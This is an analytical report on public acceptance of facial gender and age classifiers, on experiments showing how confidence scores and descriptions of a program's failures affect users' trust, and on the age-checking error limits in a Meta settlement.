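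## Does accuracy decide whether people accept being classified?

Accuracy seldom determines whether people accept software that classifies faces. In a large study of lay opinion, far more people objected to a gender guess when it could affect who got a job than when it only chose an advertisement. Most Britons support online age checks, though most expect them not to work. The evidence on gender addresses the question directly, but only for imagined uses. Surveys on age checks are about real rules and seldom ask how accurate people think the software is.

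### Whose goals does the classifier serve?

Lee and See's definition ties trust to a person's own goals, and these differ between a shop assistant, who wants to avoid an illegal sale, and a customer, who wants to buy a drink. A 17-year-old customer is more likely to get the drink if the age estimator often guesses too old, so on this definition they should trust it more than an accurate one. A 20-year-old benefits from accuracy only up to a point. If the shop kept its challenge age at 25, every customer aged 18 to 24 would still have to show proof of age even if the estimator were always right.

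Purpose, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust, therefore matters differently to the people being classified. Users consider whether the software suits the task they want done, while the people it classifies may not want to be classified at all.

*Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) describes an advertising screen in a Norwegian pizzeria that secretly guessed customers' gender, then showed salads to women and meat dishes to men. Customers found out when the software crashed and displayed its code. A more accurate classifier would have shown salads to more women, which might have pleased the restaurant but would not have helped a woman who wanted meat.

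A classifier's operator and the people being classified sometimes share a goal. According to *Facing Identity* (2024), the women-only app Giggle told users that its software would study the bone structure in a selfie to check that members were "verified girls". Women who wanted such an app had a reason to accept the check and to want it accurate. But Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman the company later excluded, had passed the software's check, so fewer errors would not have prevented that dispute.

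Accepting a classifier (thinking it is right to use it on people for a given purpose) is therefore separate from trusting its accuracy.

### The same guess for two purposes

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) asked 3,745 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge one of two hypothetical situations. In one, an advertising company used AI to judge social media users from their portraits and choose product advertisements for them. In the other, an employer used AI to judge job applicants from their photographs, and combined the results with other assessments to decide who was suitable. Participants rated eight kinds of guess the AI might make, including gender but not age, and explained each rating.

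The researchers also varied the question, using one of six words to ask whether the guess was fair, reasonable, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate. Half of the participants also saw a dictionary definition of the word. Combined with the two situations, this made 24 groups. Neither the word nor the definition made a significant difference, so the results don't depend on what people understand by "fair".

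Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people accepted gender guesses for advertising but not for hiring. The claim about hiring is a little strong. The paper's percentages imply that about 39 per cent of participants objected in the hiring situation, which is much more than the 15 per cent or so who objected in the advertising one, but not a majority. The researchers report reasons as shares of the people who objected, and the table converts them into approximate shares of all the participants whose answers they analysed.

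| Reason for objecting to a gender guess | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Gender is not relevant to the decision | 2% | 17% |
| The guess would cause harm | 4% | 10% |
| AI cannot tell | 5% | 7% |
| AI has human biases | 2% | 2% |
| All objections | 15% | 39% |

Doubts about accuracy explain little of the extra opposition to using AI to classify gender in hiring. The share of people who objected because they doubted that AI could tell someone's gender hardly changed, while the share who called gender irrelevant rose from 2 to 17 per cent. A language model sorted most of the reasons, so small differences may not mean much. The totals also include a few people whose reason did not fit their rating.

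Such doubts mattered much more for guesses about character. Ratings of whether AI should judge how likable someone is averaged 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring, on a scale where 7 meant strong disagreement. Across the four character traits studied, more than 70 per cent of objectors said that AI could not tell. Many people, then, reject software because they believe it can't do the task, and some reject it even when they believe it can. Others accept it without claiming that it works. Among people who accepted guesses about character in hiring, 55 per cent said that the trait mattered for the job, without arguing that a face could reveal it.

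We can't learn from the study how far people trust a gender classifier's accuracy, because participants saw no photographs, guesses or error rates, and the researchers did not vary how well the software worked. Someone who thought the software was right 99 times in 100 could still have objected to its use in hiring. The two situations also differ in more than their stakes. Many people think employers should ignore gender however they learn it, so some participants were probably judging the hiring decision more than the software.

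People who know more about AI seem to make similar judgments. In *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) recruited 122 people, mostly graduate and doctoral students of AI in Europe, and tested their knowledge with nine questions. They compared this group's answers with those of 122 lay Americans from the earlier study, collected in 2019 and 2020. Across all eight guesses, both groups averaged 4.54 for hiring, and 3.90 and 3.88 for advertising. The groups did not differ significantly on any single guess.

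The lay and AI-competent groups gave different reasons. Lay participants wrote more often about relevance, and 26 per cent of them called gender relevant to advertising, compared with 18 per cent of the AI-competent group. The AI-competent group more often raised ethical concerns, including discrimination.

With only about 60 people from each group judging each situation, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The groups also differed in age, sex and country, which could have hidden an effect of knowledge. A further sample of 102 European undergraduates, closer to the AI students in age and background, gave much the same ratings of gender guesses. Teaching people how classifiers work might therefore change their arguments more than their conclusions. But AI students don't necessarily know how often gender classifiers are wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how a published error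 rate would affect acceptance.

### Objections that perfect accuracy would not answer

*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports interviews with 13 transgender people, several of whom were non-binary and three of whom worked in technology. The interviewees responded to possible uses of gender classifiers in marketing, security and robots, and all 13 had serious concerns.

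Seven participants thought a machine's mistake would be worse than a person's, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that computers seem objective. One participant described the software's verdict as "a more precise mathematical analysis of me" that would make the error feel worse. Another would simply have thought, "this machine is stupid". Believing that a classifier is accurate may therefore make its mistakes more painful for the person it misjudges.

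Suppose a classifier always returned the gender people report for themselves, including non-binary genders. This assumption helps separate objections to errors from other objections, although several interviewees thought such a classifier impossible, because gender is internal and a face doesn't reveal it.

Perfectly accurate software would not misgender people, but several other objections would remain. Interviewees disliked software classifying people without their consent, and two worried that companies would store their data and perhaps sell it. None of the 13 could think of a benefit to the people being classified. One asked why a person or a robot would need to know someone's gender within 30 seconds of meeting them.

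Perfect accuracy could worsen the fear of being outed. An interviewee pointed out that being outed as transgender could cost someone their job or put them in physical danger. A transgender woman who has not come out to her colleagues has more to fear from software that recognises her gender than from software that gets it wrong. Another interviewee imagined a detector at the door of a public toilet, used to enforce a law about who may enter. If that law went by sex recorded at birth, a detector that matched the record perfectly would keep out every transgender person the law excluded.

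Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. Hamidi and colleagues recruited them mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres, and people who already disliked the technology may have been more willing to talk. None of them encountered a gender classifier during the study. However, the distinction between the objections doesn't depend on how many people hold them. Several interviewees suggested that technology should ask people how to address them, or let them confirm their gender first, which would deal with consent as well as errors.

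### Support for age checks that people expect to fail

Age checks are meant to protect children, an aim most people share. YouGov polled Britons about the checks just before and just after the main rules of the Online Safety Act took effect on 25 July 2025, and again about eight months later.

| Survey | What the question covered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Checks on pornography websites | 80% |
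| 31 July 2025 | Checks on websites that may contain pornographic material | 69% |
| Spring 2026 | "Recent rules" on pornographic, mature or potentially harmful material | 75% |
| Spring 2026 | Making all visitors to such websites verify their age, with no mention of the new rules | 79% |

YouGov suggests that media coverage of the new rules caused the dip in support in July 2025. But the second question covered a wider range of websites than the first, as Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) noted at the time. This difference alone could have lowered support.

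In the 2026 survey, only about three in ten people thought the checks would be effective at keeping under-18s from pornography (YouGov's article gives both 28 and 31 per cent), while 57 per cent thought they would be ineffective. Even among supporters, 54 per cent expected them to be ineffective, so roughly 40 per cent of Britons support rules they don't expect to work. Their approval of the purpose seems to outweigh their doubts about performance.

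Someone who thinks age estimators are accurate could still expect teenagers to get round the rules with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. YouGov's question was also about "age verification" in general. Biometric Update's *UK public mostly happy with age verification laws, campaigners less so* points out that this label also covers facial age estimation, which doesn't verify anything. Some respondents may have been thinking of passports or bank cards rather than age estimators.

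The 34 per cent of people who had encountered the checks supported them less. Their support was 63 per cent, which implies about 81 per cent among everyone else. Part of this gap arises because men were more likely to have encountered the checks and less likely to support them. Among men alone, support was 57 per cent for those who had encountered the checks and, by the same calculation, about 69 per cent for those who hadn't. Young men were the most likely to encounter the checks and the least likely to support them, so age may explain some of the remaining gap. The published results don't separate people who got a wrong result from those who got a correct one.

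The number of people who complete a check is a poor guide to how many accept being classified. According to RPC's *Online Safety*, Ofcom counted 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, and facial age estimation was one of the two most common methods. Many of the people who completed these checks may have had no view on the software and just wanted to reach the website.

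### Privacy is a different worry

Australians also strongly support age checks but have little confidence in the companies that would run them. The Social Research Centre surveyed more than 3,000 adults and 800 children aged 8 to 17 in October 2024, according to Information Age's *Government sat on age assurance research for six months*. About nine in ten adults supported age assurance (checking or estimating age) to some extent, but only 4.4 per cent fully trusted online platforms to store personal information securely, according to the Australian Government's *Age assurance consumer research findings published*. The 4.4 per cent excludes people who mostly trusted the platforms. Neither figure measures whether people thought an estimate of their age would be right.

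*Families attitudes towards age assurance* (2022), by Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had earlier found similar views among families in Britain. Parents and children supported the principle of age checks but had concerns about privacy, parental control, children's autonomy and ease of use. Guest and colleagues report that, in consultations on a European Union strategy for children online, many children and young people aged 6 to 18 also raised concerns about privacy.

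Reassuring people about privacy may increase their support for age estimation even if the software's accuracy stays the same. Privately SA's *More than half of UK adults would support an under-16 social media* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 British adults in which 13 per cent trusted online platforms with their biometric data, such as facial images. Support for age estimation rose when the survey described privacy safeguards in more detail, according to CMOtech UK. Privately sells age estimation and advertises its privacy safeguards, so it has an interest in this result.

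Accuracy can also conflict with privacy. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs observes in *New report tests digital age checks in Australia* that the most accurate methods, such as verifying someone's age from records, may intrude most on privacy. A person who doesn't want to send a passport to a pornography website could reasonably prefer a face estimate, even knowing it is less accurate.

The ICO has published a survey that asked about accuracy and privacy separately, so the two can be compared. It covered police use of facial recognition, a different technology with much higher stakes. Nearly half of respondents (49 per cent) believed that the technology might work less well for some demographic groups, but the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and the police relying on it too much. Concern about overreliance is partly about accuracy, since heavy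 reliance does more harm when the software makes mistakes. The survey also suggests that people can suspect uneven errors without having noticed any, unlike the participants who judged a gender classifier from its results.

### When the check is wrong about you

Studies of how people react when software misjudges their own age are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The early reports from Roblox described errors in both directions. The 23-year-old whom the software reportedly took for a teenager had good reason to want a more accurate check, while the child with the drawn-on moustache was trying to fool it. People whom the software classified correctly had no error to report, so these stories can't show how most players felt.

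Some adults object to age checks before any error happens. The campaign group Big Brother Watch asked Apple to remove the mandatory identity and age checks it introduced in Britain with a 2026 iPhone software update. According to Biometric Update, the group's letter argued that the checks treat adults like children, aren't required by law, won't protect children and could lock out millions of people. More accurate age estimates might lock out fewer people, but they wouldn't address the complaint about treating adults like children.

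Accuracy matters far more to a young asylum seeker, who may want to be cared for as a child, which is what an age assessment is for. Officials already mistake children for adults without the software. According to a briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, later assessments found that 17 per cent of the asylum seekers whom officials first judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were children.

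Someone in that position might welcome software that made fewer mistakes than the officials do, but would also need a way to challenge its estimate. POST reports that the ICO has warned that services could be unfair if they use age estimation without one. Even with a right to appeal, a child placed among adults could be in danger until the appeal is decided.

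## What helps people fit their trust to accuracy?

Confidence scores and descriptions of a program's weak spots can improve lay people's decisions, but the gains have been uneven and wrong scores do harm. Warning people about a program's limits has had little clear effect. The main experiments used skin cancer, city photographs, hotel reviews, satellite pictures and birds, so applying their results to gender and age classifiers is an inference. An operator can also design an age check to rely less on anyone's trust.

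| Remedy | What it could improve | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a program's accuracy and limits | Calibration | Moves the user's general level of trust up or down |
| Confidence score for each output | Resolution | Lets trust rise and fall with the reliability of each output |
| Description of where the program fails | Specificity | Lowers trust for particular kinds of case |
| Higher challenge age, error limits, appeals | None of the three | Reduces the harm that misplaced trust can do |

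### Telling people the limits, or letting them see cases

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) separated what lay users are told about a classifier from how they see it perform. Their 418 British participants each judged 15 predictions by a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, another for how closely the image resembled the program's training data, and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a small bonus.

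Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the program was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, although the mole was the same

Each participant also received one of five sets of cases, which contained different mixtures of right and wrong predictions.

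Surprisingly, people who saw a demonstration of the program's weakness trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples, by 73 points to 67. But the two groups differed both in whether they were warned and in whether they saw examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration, and that difference was not significant. Ventura and colleagues state in their abstract that disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration in the case-by-case ratings, but their design gives little reason to attribute that effect to the disclosure itself. The introductions made no significant difference on a questionnaire about the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for how readily people trusted AI in general.

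They also conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more for calibration than the introduction did. They measured calibration by how far each person's ratings lay from benchmarks such as the program's accuracy on that person's cases. For trust, the set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in this distance, and the introduction explained only about 3 per cent more.

The larger figure could arise even if nobody noticed how accurate the program was. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, and the program was right 60 per cent of the time in one set of cases and 80 per cent in another, everyone with the first set would overtrust it by 10 points and everyone with the second would undertrust it by 10. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in the distance between trust and accuracy. The variation in the ratings themselves is a better guide to what people noticed,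 and the set of cases explained only about 6 per cent of that. Resolution was therefore probably low, even though average trust was close to the accuracy people had experienced.

The participants never learned which predictions were right, and a shop assistant with an age estimator is in a similar position. Their trust fell slightly over the 15 cases, but the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included the introductions. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved with experience, though they could not reliably model how it changed over time. Experience had more effect in the speed-dating experiments, where people saw the model's score on a screen. A shop that wants its staff to learn from experience would probably have to tell them how well the device had performed, for example after testing it on volunteers of known age.

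### Confidence scores, right and wrong

A single accuracy figure gives users no reason to trust one output more than another. Suppose an age estimator is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but 95 per cent of the time on half of the customers and 65 per cent on the rest. A user who knows only the overall figure undertrusts the estimator by 15 points on the first half and overtrusts it by 15 on the second. If the estimator displayed 95 or 65 beside each answer, the user could adjust their trust to match. A user who is right 75 per cent of the time unaided on both halves could then follow the estimator when it showed 95 and their own judgement when it showed 65. They would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than either the user or the estimator alone.

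People don't always use the numbers this way. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 lay people classified 15 photographs of moles as cancer or benign, then saw a program's answer and could change their own. The program was right on 12 of the photographs. One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the program's raw score, and a third saw a score corrected to match the program's real success rate. A fourth saw the corrected score as a frequency, for example that the program would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

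People in the fourth group switched to the program's answer more often when its confidence score was higher. The score had no detectable effect on switching with the other displays. This is evidence that a well-chosen display can raise resolution, though only about a dozen people saw each display, and most participants were young and well educated.

None of the displays significantly reduced overreliance. When participants had first disagreed with the program's wrong answer, they switched to it between 44 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the display. Part of the difficulty is that a program can have high confidence in a wrong answer. In one case the program's raw confidence in its mistake was 94 per cent, although 86 per cent of participants had classified the photograph correctly before seeing the program's answer.

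The confidence scores may also be wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to guess which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence before making a final choice. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. The last column of the table below shows how much people improved on their first answers.

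| Average confidence shown | AI's advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (right) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

When scores were off by 10 points in either direction, people lost around 40 per cent or more of the benefit of the advice. They followed more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more good advice when the scores were too low. Only 26 per cent of the people shown inflated scores recognised the error, as did 29 per cent of those shown scores that were too low. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected these effects.

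In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. They also gave them feedback after every practice photograph and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of the people shown faulty confidence scores recognised the fault. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 without the extra help. People followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Because participants received the warning and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which caused the drop in trust.

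If a face classifier's confidence scores are too high for only one group, its calibration can change from one customer to the next. Most people in the first experiment failed to notice scores that were inflated throughout, and they would probably find it even harder to notice if the scores were inflated for only one customer in ten.

A general warning that the scores run high would be false for most customers and could lead staff to reject good estimates. The developer would do better to check the scores for each group before showing them to anyone, and to leave them out if they fail.

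### Descriptions of where a program fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested whether people make better decisions when told which kinds of case a program gets wrong. They recruited 225 people, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three levels of help: no program, a program's answers, or the answers plus descriptions of its weak spots. They scripted the answers so that the program got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of five in one difficult category and one of five in another. Whenever a difficult case came up, people in the groups given descriptions saw one such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

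| Task | Difficult categories | Result with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | More accurate than people without the program, but no better on the difficult cases |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant overall gain |
| Identifying birds | Two wrens; two woodpeckers | More accurate than people without the program, and than the program alone |

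Despite these two gains, people given descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in either task than people who saw only the program's answers. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well by themselves, did significantly worse when they saw the program's answers, and recovered when they read in the description that the program confused the two.

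The program was right on only 20 per cent of the fake reviews. Because there were two possible answers, participants could have been right on 80 per cent of them by reversing its verdict. Yet a description that gave the 20 per cent figure made no significant difference to their accuracy on those reviews. People may not have realised that they could reverse the verdict, or they may not have believed the figure, having read at the start that the program was 90 per cent accurate. Gender classifiers also usually choose between two labels, so a similar message about them might fail for the same reason.

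The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the program. They could still have helped people fit their trust to its accuracy on different kinds of birds, since the questionnaire asked about the program as a whole. Someone who came to trust it less on woodpeckers and more on other birds might have given the same overall rating.

Experiments that give lay users such full descriptions of a gender or age classifier are hard to find. The closest is the over-21 experiment in which telling people the program's success rates for each age group hardly changed how they used its advice. Averaged faces, visual explanations of age estimates and signs of diverse training data cannot replace these descriptions, because none of them shows how often the software is wrong about each group.

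A shop could most easily use descriptions of when the classifier errs if they concern picture conditions, because staff wouldn't have to sort customers by appearance. If a device displayed "often wrong in poor light", the shop assistant would have a reason to move the customer into better light or ask for an ID card.

### What a higher challenge age buys

The shop assistant's trust in an age estimator matters less when there is a challenge age, because the shop then checks every customer near the limit using better evidence than a face. Suppose the estimator's guesses follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. A shop with a legal limit of 18 serves 1,000 customers a week: 50 aged 17, 150 aged 20, 200 aged 27 and 600 aged 40. The table gives the expected weekly results.

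| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults who must show proof | Share of red lights that are for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 38 | 55% |
| 21 | 5 | 99 | 69% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 193 | 80% |
| 30 | Almost none | 318 | 86% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 21 stops about 14 more minors a week and challenges 61 more adults, a trade-off most shops would probably accept. Raising it from 25 to 30 stops one more minor every five weeks and challenges 125 more adults every week. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend no particular threshold because the right one depends on the application and local law.

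A higher threshold can also protect a group whose ages the software overestimates. If it overestimates them by two years, 2.3 per cent of the group's 17-year-olds pass at a challenge age of 25. At 27 the figure falls to 0.4 per cent, the same as for other 17-year-olds at 25. The shop assistant doesn't have to know who belongs to the group, and no one faces a stricter rule because of how they look. The shop does have to challenge about 55 more adults a week, if most of its customers belong to groups whose ages the software estimates without bias.

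Raising the threshold also makes false alarms a larger share of the red lights, as the last column of the table shows, so staff could start ignoring the lights at the setting that is safest in theory. A shop can reduce this risk by telling staff that a red light means "ask for proof", not that the customer is a child. Then a red light for a 24-year-old isn't a mistake and gives staff no reason to trust the device less.

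Referring doubtful cases to a second check helps only if that check is more accurate than the first. An identity card check usually is, but an assistant's opinion or a second scan by the same program may not be.

### Error limits in the Meta settlement

Regulators can also cap the error rate so that users don't have to judge it themselves. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in California signed a settlement between US states and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The settlement requires Meta to check users' ages in the states and territories that joined. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes its limits on how many minors an age-checking method may class as 18 or over in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026).

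| Method | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | One year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

The limits apply to any method of judging age, including facial estimation, but exclude minors who deliberately cheat the check. Meta must test its methods every year. It must also take on an independent auditor who can raise concerns with the states, according to the California Attorney General.

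A limit like this is more useful to a parent than the average error Roblox advertised, because it caps the share of children the check lets through. A parent who remembered "up to one in ten at 16 or 17" would have a sensible starting point for deciding how much to trust the check, provided Meta keeps to the limit and the child doesn't try to cheat.

The limits that EFF quotes depend on age alone, so a method could satisfy them while failing one group badly. Suppose one group made up nine-tenths of the 16- and 17-year-olds. If the method passed 8 per cent of that group and 28 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would be 10 per cent. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but testers would need enough people from every group. Even if a method made no mistakes on a group, the tester would have to try it on 99 people from that group to be 95 per cent confident that its error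 rate was under 3 per cent.

EFF also points out that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults a method may class as minors. Meta could therefore meet the targets by raising the threshold without improving the estimates. At a threshold of 21, the invented shop device would pass 9 per cent of 17-year-olds, which is within the 10 per cent limit, but it would stop 63 per cent of 20-year-olds. On Meta's apps, an adult classed as a minor gets a teenager's account, with a default limit of two hours a day and almost no access between midnight and six in the morning. A fairer rule would limit both kinds of error, although current estimators might not be able to meet it.

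An accuracy limit doesn't address the concerns of people who worry mainly about privacy. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that digital rights groups worry that others could leak, hack or misuse the data collected to judge age.

### Appeals correct only one kind of error

Under the settlement, Meta must give people who say it has wrongly classed them as minors a clear way to appeal, and it must decide appeals promptly and explain its decisions. Appealing takes little judgement about the software, because adults know their own age. The right to appeal also makes a wrong estimate less harmful, so a person can reasonably accept a check they don't fully trust.

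However, a 15-year-old whom the software classes as an adult has no reason to appeal. Appeals therefore reduce the number of adults with teenage accounts, but not the number of children classed as adults. They also give the operator a one-sided record of its mistakes, like that of a shop assistant who learns customers' ages only after a red light. If Meta lowered its threshold for classing users as adults, appeals would fall and the software would seem to have improved, even though more children would pass as adults.

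The settlement relies on monitoring to find those children. Meta must look for accounts that it classed as adult but whose behaviour suggests that a teenager got round the age check, and ask those users to complete another. Users who refuse get a teenager's account. EFF calls this active surveillance, and adults who behave like teenagers online may have to prove their age more than once.
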